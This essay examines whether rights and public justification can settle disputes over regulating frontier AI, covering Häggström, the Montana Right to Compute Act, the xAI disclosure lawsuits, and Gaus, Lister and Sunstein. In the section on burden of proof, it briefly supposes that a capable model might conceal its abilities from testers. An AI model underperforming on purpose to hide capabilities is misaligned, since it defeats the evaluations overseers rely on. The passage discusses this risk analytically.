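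Scanlon thinks his approach permits driving, even though some pedestrian will certainly die and her complaint is graver than that of a person who would have to take the train instead. Probability still matters, he argues, because it indicates how much care people have to take. Avoiding every act that might conceivably kill someone would ruin a person's life, so a driver who takes reasonable care has done enough. This is sensible, but the answer then depends mostly on what counts as reasonable care, and custom has not yet settled that for developers as it has for drivers.

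The release discussed earlier would save 10,000 lives through better medicine but carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. If everyone is equally likely to need the medicine, it lowers each person's risk of death by 1.25 in a million, while the chance of catastrophe raises that risk by one in a million. Everyone's prospects improve slightly, so Frick's kind of test permits the release. But if medicine from the same model reached only the richest billion people, it would lower their risk by ten in a million each, while the other seven billion would bear the extra risk and get nothing. Any of those seven billion could reasonably object.

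Applied afterwards, the test compares someone who dies in the catastrophe with someone who dies for lack of the medicine. Each loses a life, so neither complaint is stronger. To decide between them, one has to count people and consider how probable each outcome was, the sort of calculation contractualists hoped to avoid. If the release promised only a more entertaining chatbot, it would clearly fail the same test, at least where the developer could have made it safer at modest cost.

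Both versions also have trouble accounting for what makes extinction distinctive. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together gives each person the same risk of death as an arrangement that will kill about 8,000 people scattered around the world. Applied beforehand, the test treats the two options the same. Applied afterwards, it may even favour risking extinction, because the arrangement will almost certainly leave victims with a complaint, while the gamble will probably leave nobody with one.

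### The taxi driver who asks

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks developers have already gone too far, and he reaches this conclusion without a complete theory of risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he describes a taxi driver who finds a canal bridge lifting and asks the family in the back whether he should jump it. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

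He compares this with the decision by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the stakes were far larger on both sides, and Altman had asked few or none of the people he might endanger, while the taxi driver at least asked. Häggström believes all these differences strengthen Altman's duty of restraint. One could object that the larger stakes don't strengthen it, because the benefits of a useful model are also much larger than five minutes. He replies that in both cases the possible loss exceeds the hoped-for gain by many orders of magnitude.

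OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no such catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence that he was wrong. A driver who jumps the bridge may land safely even if the jump was dangerous, and Häggström's estimate of the risk, "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", was for the continued development of AI rather than this release alone.

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of killing him, and he supposes that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would tolerate from continued AI development. Aaronson set his own at 2%, because he hoped that AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström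 doesn't give his own figure, but he warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

It may be reasonable for Aaronson to accept a 2% chance of his own death in return for some protection against other disasters. But his willingness to accept that risk doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on someone who would accept only 0.01%.

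Häggström uses an argument of Hansson's to reject requiring developers to get everyone's informed consent, the way doctors get a patient's before surgery. If each person could veto a project, hardly any railway or power station would ever have been built. If refusals could be overridden, it would not be informed consent, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Surgeons can respect refusals because they treat patients one at a time, whereas a developer cannot release a world-changing model for only the people who want it.

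Häggström asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed electorate, in elections centred on AI risk. He thinks developers need it even if no catastrophe happens, since success would still transform work and most other parts of society. The proposal is attractive, but it is better understood as a claim about who may decide than as an appeal to individual rights. If I have a right that you not gamble with my life, my neighbours cannot waive it by outvoting me. An American election could also at most express the consent of Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk. And if democratic consent is what matters, voters could authorise the release Häggström fears.

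He places the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before release that the risk is small. He doubts they can do this with current methods. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model might conceal its abilities from its testers, and the testers are exposed to the model while they examine it. If he is right, then T, applied with his burden of proof, would block every sufficiently capable model and so amount to P.

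### A right to compute

Opponents of constraint would place that burden on the government. Montana did so in April 2025, when its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act*. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises the law as "a clear default of freedom". In the act, legislators found that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computers, software and machine learning.

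If a restriction on the private use of such tools for lawful purposes infringes those rights, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A compelling interest is one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centres. They do not include catastrophic risk, but the list is open-ended, and preventing mass death would surely qualify.

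A state pre-release test like T would more likely fail on "demonstrably necessary". Officials would have to show that the danger was real and that nothing milder would deal with it, when most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company. R would be more likely to pass, because a duty to publish a safety plan barely restricts what a company does with its computers. It would also help produce the evidence officials need to justify a stricter measure. The Act itself imposes a similarly light duty by requiring anyone who puts an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to be able to shut the system down.

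The Act probably has little practical effect on frontier developers. It limits only state and local government in Montana, and a later legislature could repeal it. It also protects computing only "for lawful purposes", so a court would have to decide whether the state could avoid the test by first making a kind of training unlawful. The Act is useful here because it clearly states the position that whoever wants a constraint must prove it is needed.

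The appeal to property is a weaker moral argument than it may appear, because owning something has never included permission to endanger others with it. Even Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, remarked that owning a knife lets him leave it wherever he likes except in your chest. Whether releasing a model is more like selling a knife or throwing one depends on what the model is likely to do, not on who owns the chips.

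The freedom to innovate has a different basis. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. People can deal with problems as they arise. His main reason is that a society that plans around worst-case outcomes will miss many of the best ones. If a treatment is never developed, the patients it would have saved have nobody to represent them at a hearing.

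This is a good argument for most software. A bad photo-editing app harms few people, and its maker can withdraw it the next day. But the argument depends on being able to repair the harm later, and Thierer himself allows for some precaution where a technology threatens immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. It is also less a claim about rights than a prediction that freedom has good results. Its advantage is that evidence could confirm or refute it, but a developer therefore can't use it as a trump against someone with contrary evidence. The wider claim that coercion always needs a special justification is separate and belongs with the question of what each person could accept.

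### Free speech and disclosure laws

In American courts, constitutional rights have so far helped developers more than people who fear the technology. One reason is that the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not oblige government to protect people from private violence. An American is therefore unlikely to win as the families did in the Istanbul case, whereas a company that objects to a law has an obvious claim to bring.

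The leading test is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whatever the company's size, to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources, their approximate size and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague, and would destroy trade secrets by forcing their disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as calling those secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public".

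The result will depend largely on how strictly the judges decide to scrutinize the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three standards. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, much as under Montana's Act, and it seldom wins. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and requires a substantial interest, a law that directly advances it, and no more regulation than necessary. Under the most lenient standard, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this standard are upheld.

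On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the state had asked for too much.

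xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so it may leave the constitutional question open.

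The safety laws could be more vulnerable than AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could extend to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though it interviewed a lawyer on California's side who expects the state to win. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. They describe a California law requiring online services to report on risks to children, which the Ninth Circuit blocked because it made businesses "opine on" harmful content. A developer could similarly object to summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, since it has to use the legislature's definition of a catastrophe and express a view about a disputed danger. The state could answer that the developer chooses its own thresholds and reports only what it has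 done.

Both the public and the developers can appeal to free speech in this dispute. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free expression, sides with California in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, because people also have an interest in receiving accurate information about what they buy. A developer's speech rights can also protect the public. Hasib and Eko report that the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court in California granted an injunction and called the government's conduct retaliation for protected speech.

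Litigation can also change the law before any judge rules on the rights at issue. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the law's rules on algorithmic discrimination violated equal protection. The parties then jointly asked the court to pause the case, noting that legislators might replace the law, which they did in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new version, due to take effect in January 2027, as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The Act's replacement is therefore not evidence that the original violated anyone's freedom of speech.

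### Rights when philosophy is stuck

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse thinks that human rights are indispensable, but that governments can't settle these conflicts by appealing to human rights in general, even though nearly every state professes to accept them. Someone who invokes dignity needs some idea of what gives people dignity, what counts as harming them and who has rights at all, and philosophers disagree about all three.

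Risse describes the dispute as a "structural stalemate", in which several positions remain rationally defensible, no argument decisively refutes any of them, and clearer definitions do not bring the sides together. For example, a Kantian might object to mass political manipulation by AI because it treats citizens as things, while a consequentialist might object because it does harm. They agree until someone proposes a form of manipulation that seems to do more good than harm. AI systems might also have rights themselves. Risse fears both that people might mistreat a conscious system and that a company might cite its model's "welfare" to avoid transparency.

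He worries most about false resolution, where an agency adopts a working definition because it has to act, and after some years everyone treats that definition as the truth. He therefore wants laws to state what is uncertain, assign responsibility to identifiable people, and include review periods and expiry dates.

Even so, where the stakes are asymmetric and irreversible, he would use rights as "side-constraints", Nozick's term for limits on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Risse's examples are loss of liberty, denial of essential benefits, large-scale political manipulation and lethal force. He gives two reasons. Many ethical traditions agree that such actions need special justification, even though they disagree about why. And people who work with human rights have long experience of operating across religions and moral theories, by demanding that those with power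 give reasons, face challenges and provide a remedy.

His second reason is the better one for frontier AI. In most of his examples, an institution does something to a particular person, such as imprisoning or killing them, and it is fairly clear when it has violated a right. A release that might contribute to a disaster raises Nozick's question about probability again. But demands for reasons, a chance to challenge decisions, and a remedy apply to uncertain dangers too, and the demand for a remedy explains why irreversibility matters so much. A court can lift an unjustified ban and award the company damages, but it can do nothing for people who have died in a catastrophe that the law should have prevented.

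This asymmetry is a real argument for caution, but it doesn't apply equally to every loss caused by delay. A developer can usually recover from losing six months of revenue, but a patient's death during those months is as irreversible as a death in a disaster.

### Which conflicts rights resolve

Rights do rule out the most extreme claims on both sides. No plausible right to property or innovation lets a company knowingly expose the public to grave danger for profit, and no plausible right to safety gives every person on Earth a veto over new technology. This leaves many positions open, but it excludes some that people in the debate hold.

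R fits comfortably within the limits set by developers' rights. Publishing a safety plan takes little away from those rights, provided that the duty covers facts and the company's own practices and exempts real trade secrets. It also lets people learn something about a danger that others have created for them. Because of the free-speech cases, an American legislature may have to redraft R, and a court could conceivably strike it down, but those cases give a European legislature no reason to hesitate.

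With T, rights mostly determine what each side would have to show. Blocking a release interferes seriously with a business and perhaps with expression, so officials should need good evidence of danger, and the company should be able to appeal. Häggström and the Montana legislature disagree about how good that evidence has to be, and each would make the other side prove its case. While the evidence remains poor, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to move the burden towards developers as models become more dangerous, but rights do not determine when it should shift.

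Even people who rank the right to life above everything else disagree about P. The welfare-minded party invokes that right on behalf of patients who would die waiting for new medicine, and the party devoted to future generations can invoke it on behalf of all eight billion people now alive. To choose between them, a judge would have to estimate how many lives are at stake on each side and how likely each loss is.

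## Must a constraint be acceptable to everyone it binds?

Since rights do not settle the hardest of these disputes, some philosophers would look instead for a rule that every party in the invented legislature has good reason to accept, even if most would have preferred a different one. Under this requirement, which they call public justification, a coercive rule needs the support of reasons that each person it binds can accept.

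Suppose Congress banned superintelligence because only God may create minds. An atheist engineer would have to obey or face punishment, even though she thinks the only reason given for the ban is false. Defenders of public justification can object to the ban without claiming that the religious argument is mistaken. They think citizens are free and equal, so each is entitled to judge the reasons for the laws she lives under. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes the philosopher Charles Larmore, who connects the idea to "the sort of respect we owe one another in the political realm".

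The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a law as publicly justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it, meaning a reason that none of her other reasons defeats. People can have such a reason and still reject the law out of selfishness or confusion, so an opinion poll would not show whether it is publicly justified. A chief executive who opposes safety testing only because it would shrink his bonus therefore has no veto. Most theorists consider what better-informed and more consistent versions of real citizens would accept. They disagree about how far to take this, since a citizen may not care what a perfectly rational version of herself would think.

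It also matters who belongs to the public. A constraint on frontier developers directly binds only a few companies, but theorists usually count all the citizens of a state, including the companies' employees and the citizens the companies might endanger. A farmer in Chad who bears some of the risk from an American model usually doesn't count, and neither do people not yet born, who matter only because some living citizens care about them.

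### Shared reasons or each person's own

John Rawls, the American philosopher who did most to develop the idea, thought that people who reason freely will always disagree about religion and the good life. He therefore wanted citizens to settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice using political reasons they share, such as equal liberty. Each citizen could then connect the result to her own deeper beliefs, an arrangement Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

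Public safety is plausibly one of these shared reasons, and it can support T, under which a public body tests models before release and can block them. The claim that thinking machines offend God cannot support a ban in the same way, and the claim that the universe would contain more pleasure if AI systems replaced us cannot count against one.

But this restricts the arguments for laws more than the laws themselves. A legislator could defend any of the four options with shared reasons: freedom of enterprise (N), the public's need for information (R), safety (T), or the survival of the citizens (P). Reasonable people would weigh those reasons differently, and on Rawls's approach they could then vote. Rawls probably would not have applied his test to a 72-hour reporting deadline, though an indefinite ban on a technology might be important enough for it to apply.

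Gerald Gaus, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, thought the search for shared reasons had failed. In his 2011 essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he points out that religious citizens have not kept their faith out of politics, and that philosophers who restricted themselves to secular reasons still split into sects. He would let each citizen judge a rule by everything she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this approach, known as convergence, to a trade of apples for bananas, which leaves both people better off without requiring either to share the other's tastes.

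Gaus thus admits more reasons into politics than Rawls. He may also permit fewer laws, because a citizen can reject a law for any of those reasons.

### The rules that everyone prefers to no rule

Gaus compares each proposed law with having no rule on the matter, because hardly any law would pass if it had to be everyone's favourite. He keeps the proposals that every member of the public ranks above no rule. If everyone prefers both A and B to no rule, it would be irrational to settle for no rule because they cannot agree on which is better. Gaus also discards any proposal that everyone thinks worse than some other. A legislature may then choose among the remaining rules, the eligible set, by voting or some other reasonable procedure.

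*Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister, 2011) reprints an example of Gaus's in which four citizens, Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris, consider four proposed laws, A, B, C and D. Charlie likes C best and Doris likes D best. But Betty and Doris think C is worse than no law, and Alf thinks the same of D, so only A and B are eligible. Charlie and Doris lose their favourites but still get a law they prefer to none.

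In the invented legislature, R is the duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, and N means having no special rule. The liberty party ranks R first, then N, T and P. The other three parties also prefer R to N, so R is the only eligible option. T fails because the liberty party prefers N, even though two of the other parties rank T first and the third ranks it second. P, the ban, fails because both the liberty party and the party concerned with people now alive prefer N.

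Gaus thinks that public justification favours limited government because the citizen most averse to coercion sets the limit, however strongly others favour more. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) calls this a "classical tilt", meaning towards the classical liberalism of writers such as John Stuart Mill. The tilt is limited, since he also accepts that many systems of property are eligible and that most or all of them include transfer payments.

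R passes only because of how the example describes the liberty party. If even one reasonable libertarian ranks N above R, nothing is eligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this "empty set" objection as the most powerful one against public justification. Gaus replies that people gain so much from having shared rules that they will accept rules they think far from ideal. His reply is convincing for property, because without property rules a farmer could not count on harvesting what she planted. It is less convincing for frontier AI, because most countries got along without special rules for it until recently.

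Gaus's reply is weakest when the parties disagree about facts. The four parties all believe the risk is real, but a well-informed citizen who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero has little reason to accept even R's modest burdens, whatever she values. Under Gaus's test, her doubt about the evidence alone would block the rule for everyone.

### When the alternative is worse

The result also depends on assuming that N is what happens if no rule passes. Suppose the alternative is instead E, under which officials can block any model without having to publish their reasons. Something like this is possible, since federal officials held back particular models in June 2026 without a statute written for that purpose.

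The liberty party would hate this arbitrary power but might still prefer it to a ban, and so put E just above P. The party concerned with people now alive might do the same, because officials would probably let most new medicines through. The other two parties might put E just above N, because officials with unpublished criteria might stop a dangerous model that its developer would have released, even though they would protect the future unreliably and would not be very accountable.

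All four parties now prefer both R and T to the alternative, so both are eligible. Nobody's values have changed, and everyone still ranks the original options in the same order. The liberty party still prefers N to T, but it can't use that preference to block T, because N is no longer what happens when the parties fail to agree.

| If no rule passes | Options that everyone prefers to it |
|---|---|
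| N: no special rule | R |
| E: unpublished official discretion | R and T |
| P: a ban until developers show safety | None |

The last row describes a legislature that starts with a ban in force, perhaps because its members think nobody may endanger the public without permission. The party devoted to future generations ranks no option above P, so it would reject every alternative and the ban would stay. A unanimity requirement therefore favors people who like the baseline, since one reasonable objector is enough to keep it.

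A follower of Gaus would object that E cannot be the baseline, because E is itself coercion. Two parties rank it below N, so it fails the test and the legislature should abolish it. Gaus compares laws with "a condition of liberty", not with whatever the government is doing. He has good reason to, because if the government's actual conduct set the baseline, a president could make a harsh law acceptable to everyone by threatening to do something worse if it didn't pass.

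But sometimes a legislature cannot abolish E. A state cannot repeal a federal law, and Congress may lack the votes to override a veto. One party would prefer N to T, but those legislators cannot choose N. T would leave all four parties better off by their own standards than E does, which seems a good reason to enact it. That would not show that T would be justified if E disappeared.

Andrew Lister, a political theorist at Queen's University in Canada, argues that the baseline is open to dispute even without an option like E. One reason is that the baseline depends on how legislators divide up the issues. He imagines that some reasonable person rejects a law against smoking in bars. Judged by itself, the law fails the test. But if legislators combine it with the ban on smoking in aeroplanes and compare the package with having no smoking laws, even that person may prefer the package.

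Congress could do much the same with T. The Senate draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The liberty party might reject the power alone and still prefer the package to fifty different sets of state rules. Gaus would treat two issues as separate only if nobody's view of what is acceptable on one depends on how the other is settled. As Lister points out, a single reasonable citizen who sees a connection could then force everyone to judge the issues together. But if legislators may bundle whatever they like, an unpopular rule can pass because it is attached to a popular one.

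Lister also argues that if coercion needs everyone's acceptance, additional coercion should need it too. On this stricter version, everyone must prefer T to R, assuming that R is less coercive. The liberty party prefers R, so T fails even when E is the baseline. Gaus rejects the stricter version because it confuses being acceptable with being best. He adds that a person may think a law's benefits begin only at a higher level of coercion, for example that published safety plans are useless unless officials can act on them. Lister replies that this person would then not rank R above N either, so R would fail as well. But he sees a problem with the stricter version, since the more finely it divides degrees of coercion, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator.

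Lister concludes that reasonable people will disagree about which laws are eligible. This is a problem for the view that a law binds only those who could not reasonably reject it, because a developer could choose a favourable baseline, decide that a testing law fails against it, and consider itself free to ignore that law. He therefore treats public justification as an ideal that guides lawmakers and citizens, and denies that it can determine which laws have authority. This seems right, because courts could hardly enforce a testing law if each company could exempt itself by redescribing the alternatives.

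Lister's own version is closer to Rawls's. He holds that legislators should set aside any reason that people reasonably reject, but may still pass the law for other reasons. A reviewer of his book *Public Reason and Political Community* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this lets the state coerce a citizen who thinks the shared reasons count against the law. Lister defends his version as a form of civic friendship, but the reviewer doubts that friends would treat each other this way.

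### Is leaving developers alone neutral?

Gaus treats the absence of a rule as the baseline because he accepts a presumption in favour of liberty. In the words of the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, "liberty should be the norm, coercion always needs some special justification." The demand for public justification does not include this presumption, because it covers what would justify a coercive law but not what should happen when the justification fails. Gaus acknowledges that the presumption needs its own argument.

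A natural argument is that someone who pursues her own plans claims no authority over other people, while someone who stops her does. This works well for a company that makes a chess program, but less well for one whose plans might kill people who have no part in them.

N also involves more state coercion than it may appear to. In *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, Lister (2010) gives the example of a state that punishes assault in public but permits it at home. If the state then bans domestic assault, it starts punishing the batterer but stops punishing the neighbour who intervenes. Similarly, under N, the police would arrest people who broke into a data centre to stop a training run they thought might kill them. The state would be using force so that the developer could go ahead.

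The philosopher David Estlund replies that these are separate laws. One could forbid the activity and also forbid private citizens to interfere with it, and each prohibition adds some coercion. On this view, N is less coercive than T because it contains fewer prohibitions. Lister answers that nobody can measure coercion by counting prohibitions. A society with freedom of conscience and many traffic lights is not more coercive than one with neither. Lister's argument seems stronger, but it shows only that reasonable people can disagree about whether N leaves the public freer than T, not that N is worse.

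Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a different reason to doubt that N is neutral. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that the people who build frontier AI hold unusual values and will act on them unless someone intervenes. He mainly criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing in total, no matter whose it is. If AI systems could be conscious and turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, a total utilitarian might have to favour giving them nearly everything, even if humanity died out.

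Hendrycks's evidence that developers think this way is rather thin. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept the end of humanity because AI will be morally better than people, and one in twenty because it will be fitter to survive. The essay cites no survey for either estimate. It also lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's leaders with founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that Hendrycks considers close to utilitarianism. But people can marry or live together without sharing a moral theory, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of those he names would endorse extinction. He worries that they might still accept some risk of it for an enormous amount of future wellbeing.

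Caring about total wellbeing also doesn't always lead to recklessness. In the invented legislature, the party most concerned with the vast number of people who might live later wants a ban. A utilitarian who expects happy AI systems to fill the future could reach a very different conclusion, but that depends on further beliefs about consciousness and what will happen after humans lose control.

Hendrycks's remedy would also have trouble passing a test of public justification. He suggests that the government may one day block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. He also suggests aligning AI with common-sense morality and offers a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those one is more closely connected to. A utilitarian has no obvious reason to accept Eigenism, and excluding people from influence because of their moral beliefs is hard to reconcile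 with respecting them as equals.

But part of his argument holds even if developers' values are entirely ordinary. An executive still has to decide how much danger to accept for a faster cure. Under N, she makes that decision by her own values, and the consequences fall on everyone else too.

A defender of the presumption could reply that the executive is not coercing anyone. She gives no orders, and the demand for public justification usually applies only to people who do. This difference explains why N does not need the same kind of justification as T. But the public cannot opt out of a catastrophe any more than a company can opt out of a law. If N lets one group's values determine what happens to everyone, it is hard to see why the liberty party's objection to T should be decisive while the dignity party's objection to N is given no weight. The presumption is weaker for releasing a frontier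 model than for activities in which people mainly risk their own lives, where it is strongest.

Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher at Tulane University, gives another reason not to let developers' values decide whether a constraint is justified. In *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that the potential victim of a wrong may resist it without having to justify the resistance by the wrongdoer's own values. A woman who fights off a mugger doesn't have to show that he has reason to approve. If releasing a dangerous model wrongs the public, the law may prevent it even if the developer would rank every constraint below N. But one first has to show that the release would wrong people, which is much harder than with a mugging because people dispute the risks.

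Gaus could grant some of this, because he distinguishes permissible force from authority. Perhaps the state may use force to stop the developer even though the developer has no duty to obey. But he suspects that such laws would be too much like threats, which can be made or ignored without wrongdoing.

Developers' values also reach the public through their models. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that three methods of giving a model acceptable values all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement. The methods are collecting moral judgments from large numbers of people, training the model on human ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written list of principles. In their view, these methods give someone who disagrees with a model's verdict on a controversial question no good reason to believe it is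 correct, and no good political reason to accept it anyway.

Gaus and Rawls apply a similar standard to laws, but Schuster and Kilov apply theirs to the outputs of AI systems. Their standard may be too strict for a chatbot's answer, which a user can ignore. It is more reasonable when a hospital or government agency relies on a model to make decisions about people who cannot go elsewhere. If the argument is right, a legislature could not avoid the dispute over values by ordering developers to align their models with "human values", since someone would still have to decide whose values to use. R avoids this problem because a developer can publish its safety plan even if people disagree about what its models should value.

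### Does the test defeat itself?

Some people reject the requirement that laws be acceptable to everyone. Someone devoted to future generations, for example, may think preventing extinction matters more than satisfying libertarians. If the state may not act on principles that reasonable people reject, and reasonable people reject this requirement, then apparently the state may not act on the requirement either.

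Estlund replies that only the objections of "qualified" people count, so the test survives as long as all of them accept it. They must also agree on who is qualified. Lister doubts that they would, because people tend to find views close to their own reasonable. Someone near one edge of the qualified group will probably consider some people just outside it qualified and reject some at the opposite edge. Estlund could solve this by making acceptance of the correct standard part of the definition of "qualified", but then all qualified people would accept it only by definition.

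Gaus's version can avoid the objection more easily. It requires people to have reason to accept laws, not the philosophical doctrines behind them, so Lister thinks it need not apply to itself. The philosopher Steven Wall raises a related objection, that citizens may also disagree about whether a particular law meets the requirement. Paul Billingham replies, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, that the correct view of public justification should prevail even if some citizens deny that the laws satisfy it.

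This reply is consistent, but it makes public justification more like the foundational arguments it seemed to replace, because its defenders would now apply a moral principle they consider correct to people who reasonably reject it. The dignity party may wonder why it can't do the same with its own principle. One answer is that public justification only limits what people may force others to do, and doesn't make anyone serve a goal they reject. That distinction is fair if only an unjustified law can wrong people, but it won't satisfy someone who would die because one party's objection kept T from passing.

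### Who counts as reasonable?

Nearly every version of the test ignores some objections, since otherwise one fanatic could veto every law. Richard Arneson, a philosopher who debated Gaus, thinks the difficulty is deciding which objections to ignore. In *The Religious Fundamentalist and Nonsectarian Liberalism* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he guesses that he and Gaus would both exclude the Christian fundamentalist. A test meant to respect people by requiring their agreement may not seem respectful to the fundamentalist, whose agreement it doesn't require.

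The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that laws affect unreasonable people as much as anyone else, so if other people's agreement matters, theirs should too. Lister replies that unreasonable people keep their votes and their freedom of speech. Citizens who accept public justification only disregard unreasonable objections when deciding how to vote. This partly answers Raz's objection, but keeping these rights may make little practical difference to a person who loses every vote because others ignore his reasons.

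It would be unfair to call people unreasonable just because they reject a particular constraint. Rawls instead defines reasonable people by their dispositions, such as being willing to offer others terms they could accept and refusing to repress other reasonable views. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom Hendrycks quotes, said it would be "OK" for AI to cause human extinction if humans were holding the universe back. A person who tried to bring that about without anyone's permission would be offering others no terms, so we can dismiss that person's objection to R without assuming that R is a good law.

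The citizen who doubts the danger is a harder case. She may listen carefully to her opponents, offer them fair terms, and still rank N above R because she has read the evidence and finds it weak. She is reasonable on Rawls's description. If her ranking counts, Gaus's test rules out even a duty to publish a safety plan. A theorist could exclude her by also requiring reasonable people to take the risk seriously, but R would then be acceptable to everyone only because the theorist had excluded the people who reject it.

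## Can people agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons?

A citizen who doubts that frontier AI is dangerous might still support R, the duty to publish safety plans and report incidents. She may think customers should know what they are buying, or expect the published plans to show that the fears are unfounded. Legislators who want her vote don't have to change her mind about the danger, as long as she agrees on the rule.

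### Agreement without a shared theory

People can accept a rule or an outcome, and perhaps a modest explanation of it, while disagreeing about the deeper reasons or having none. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). For example, people may support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant may contain a useful medicine.

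Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to punish each crime as severely as it deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about which crimes deserved more punishment. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking specific changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commissioners gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

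People can also accept a general principle and disagree about what follows from it. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators do something similar when they create an agency and agree only that its rules must be "reasonable" or "feasible", which leaves most of the hard decisions to officials. Sunstein is more interested in agreement on particulars. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he writes that people in legal disputes who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular.

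He argues that such agreements let people who have to live together settle a dispute without attacking one another's deepest commitments. They also take less time than a search for first principles and leave room for people to change their minds. The losing side loses less, too: "They lose a decision, but not the world." A libertarian legislator can lose the vote on R without the state declaring that liberty matters less than safety.

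Most of these reasons concern judges, who sit in groups, have many cases to decide and usually lack a democratic mandate. Sunstein sees no similar taboo on large theories in democratic politics, and he thinks they contributed to the American Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement. So a legislature can properly argue about how much future generations matter, though it may not finish in time to pass a law.

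### One reporting rule, three kinds of agreement

Suppose the four parties in the invented legislature are considering a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The liberty party wants people to know about dangers so they can make their own choices. The party concerned with people now alive hopes early warnings will save lives, and the party devoted to future generations hopes an early warning will prevent extinction. The dignity party wants accountable officials to know what a company's machines have done. If the parties agree only that officials cannot respond to incidents they have not heard about, and pass the rule on that basis, they have an incompletely theorized agreement.

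In an overlapping consensus, which Rawls hoped for, the parties first agree on a principle. For example, they might agree that anyone who exposes others to serious danger owes them an account of it. Each party would support this principle on moral grounds from its own outlook, and they would then derive the reporting rule from it. Sunstein considers his own idea related to Rawls's but "far from the same", because Rawls looks mainly for abstractions that can unite people who disagree about particulars.

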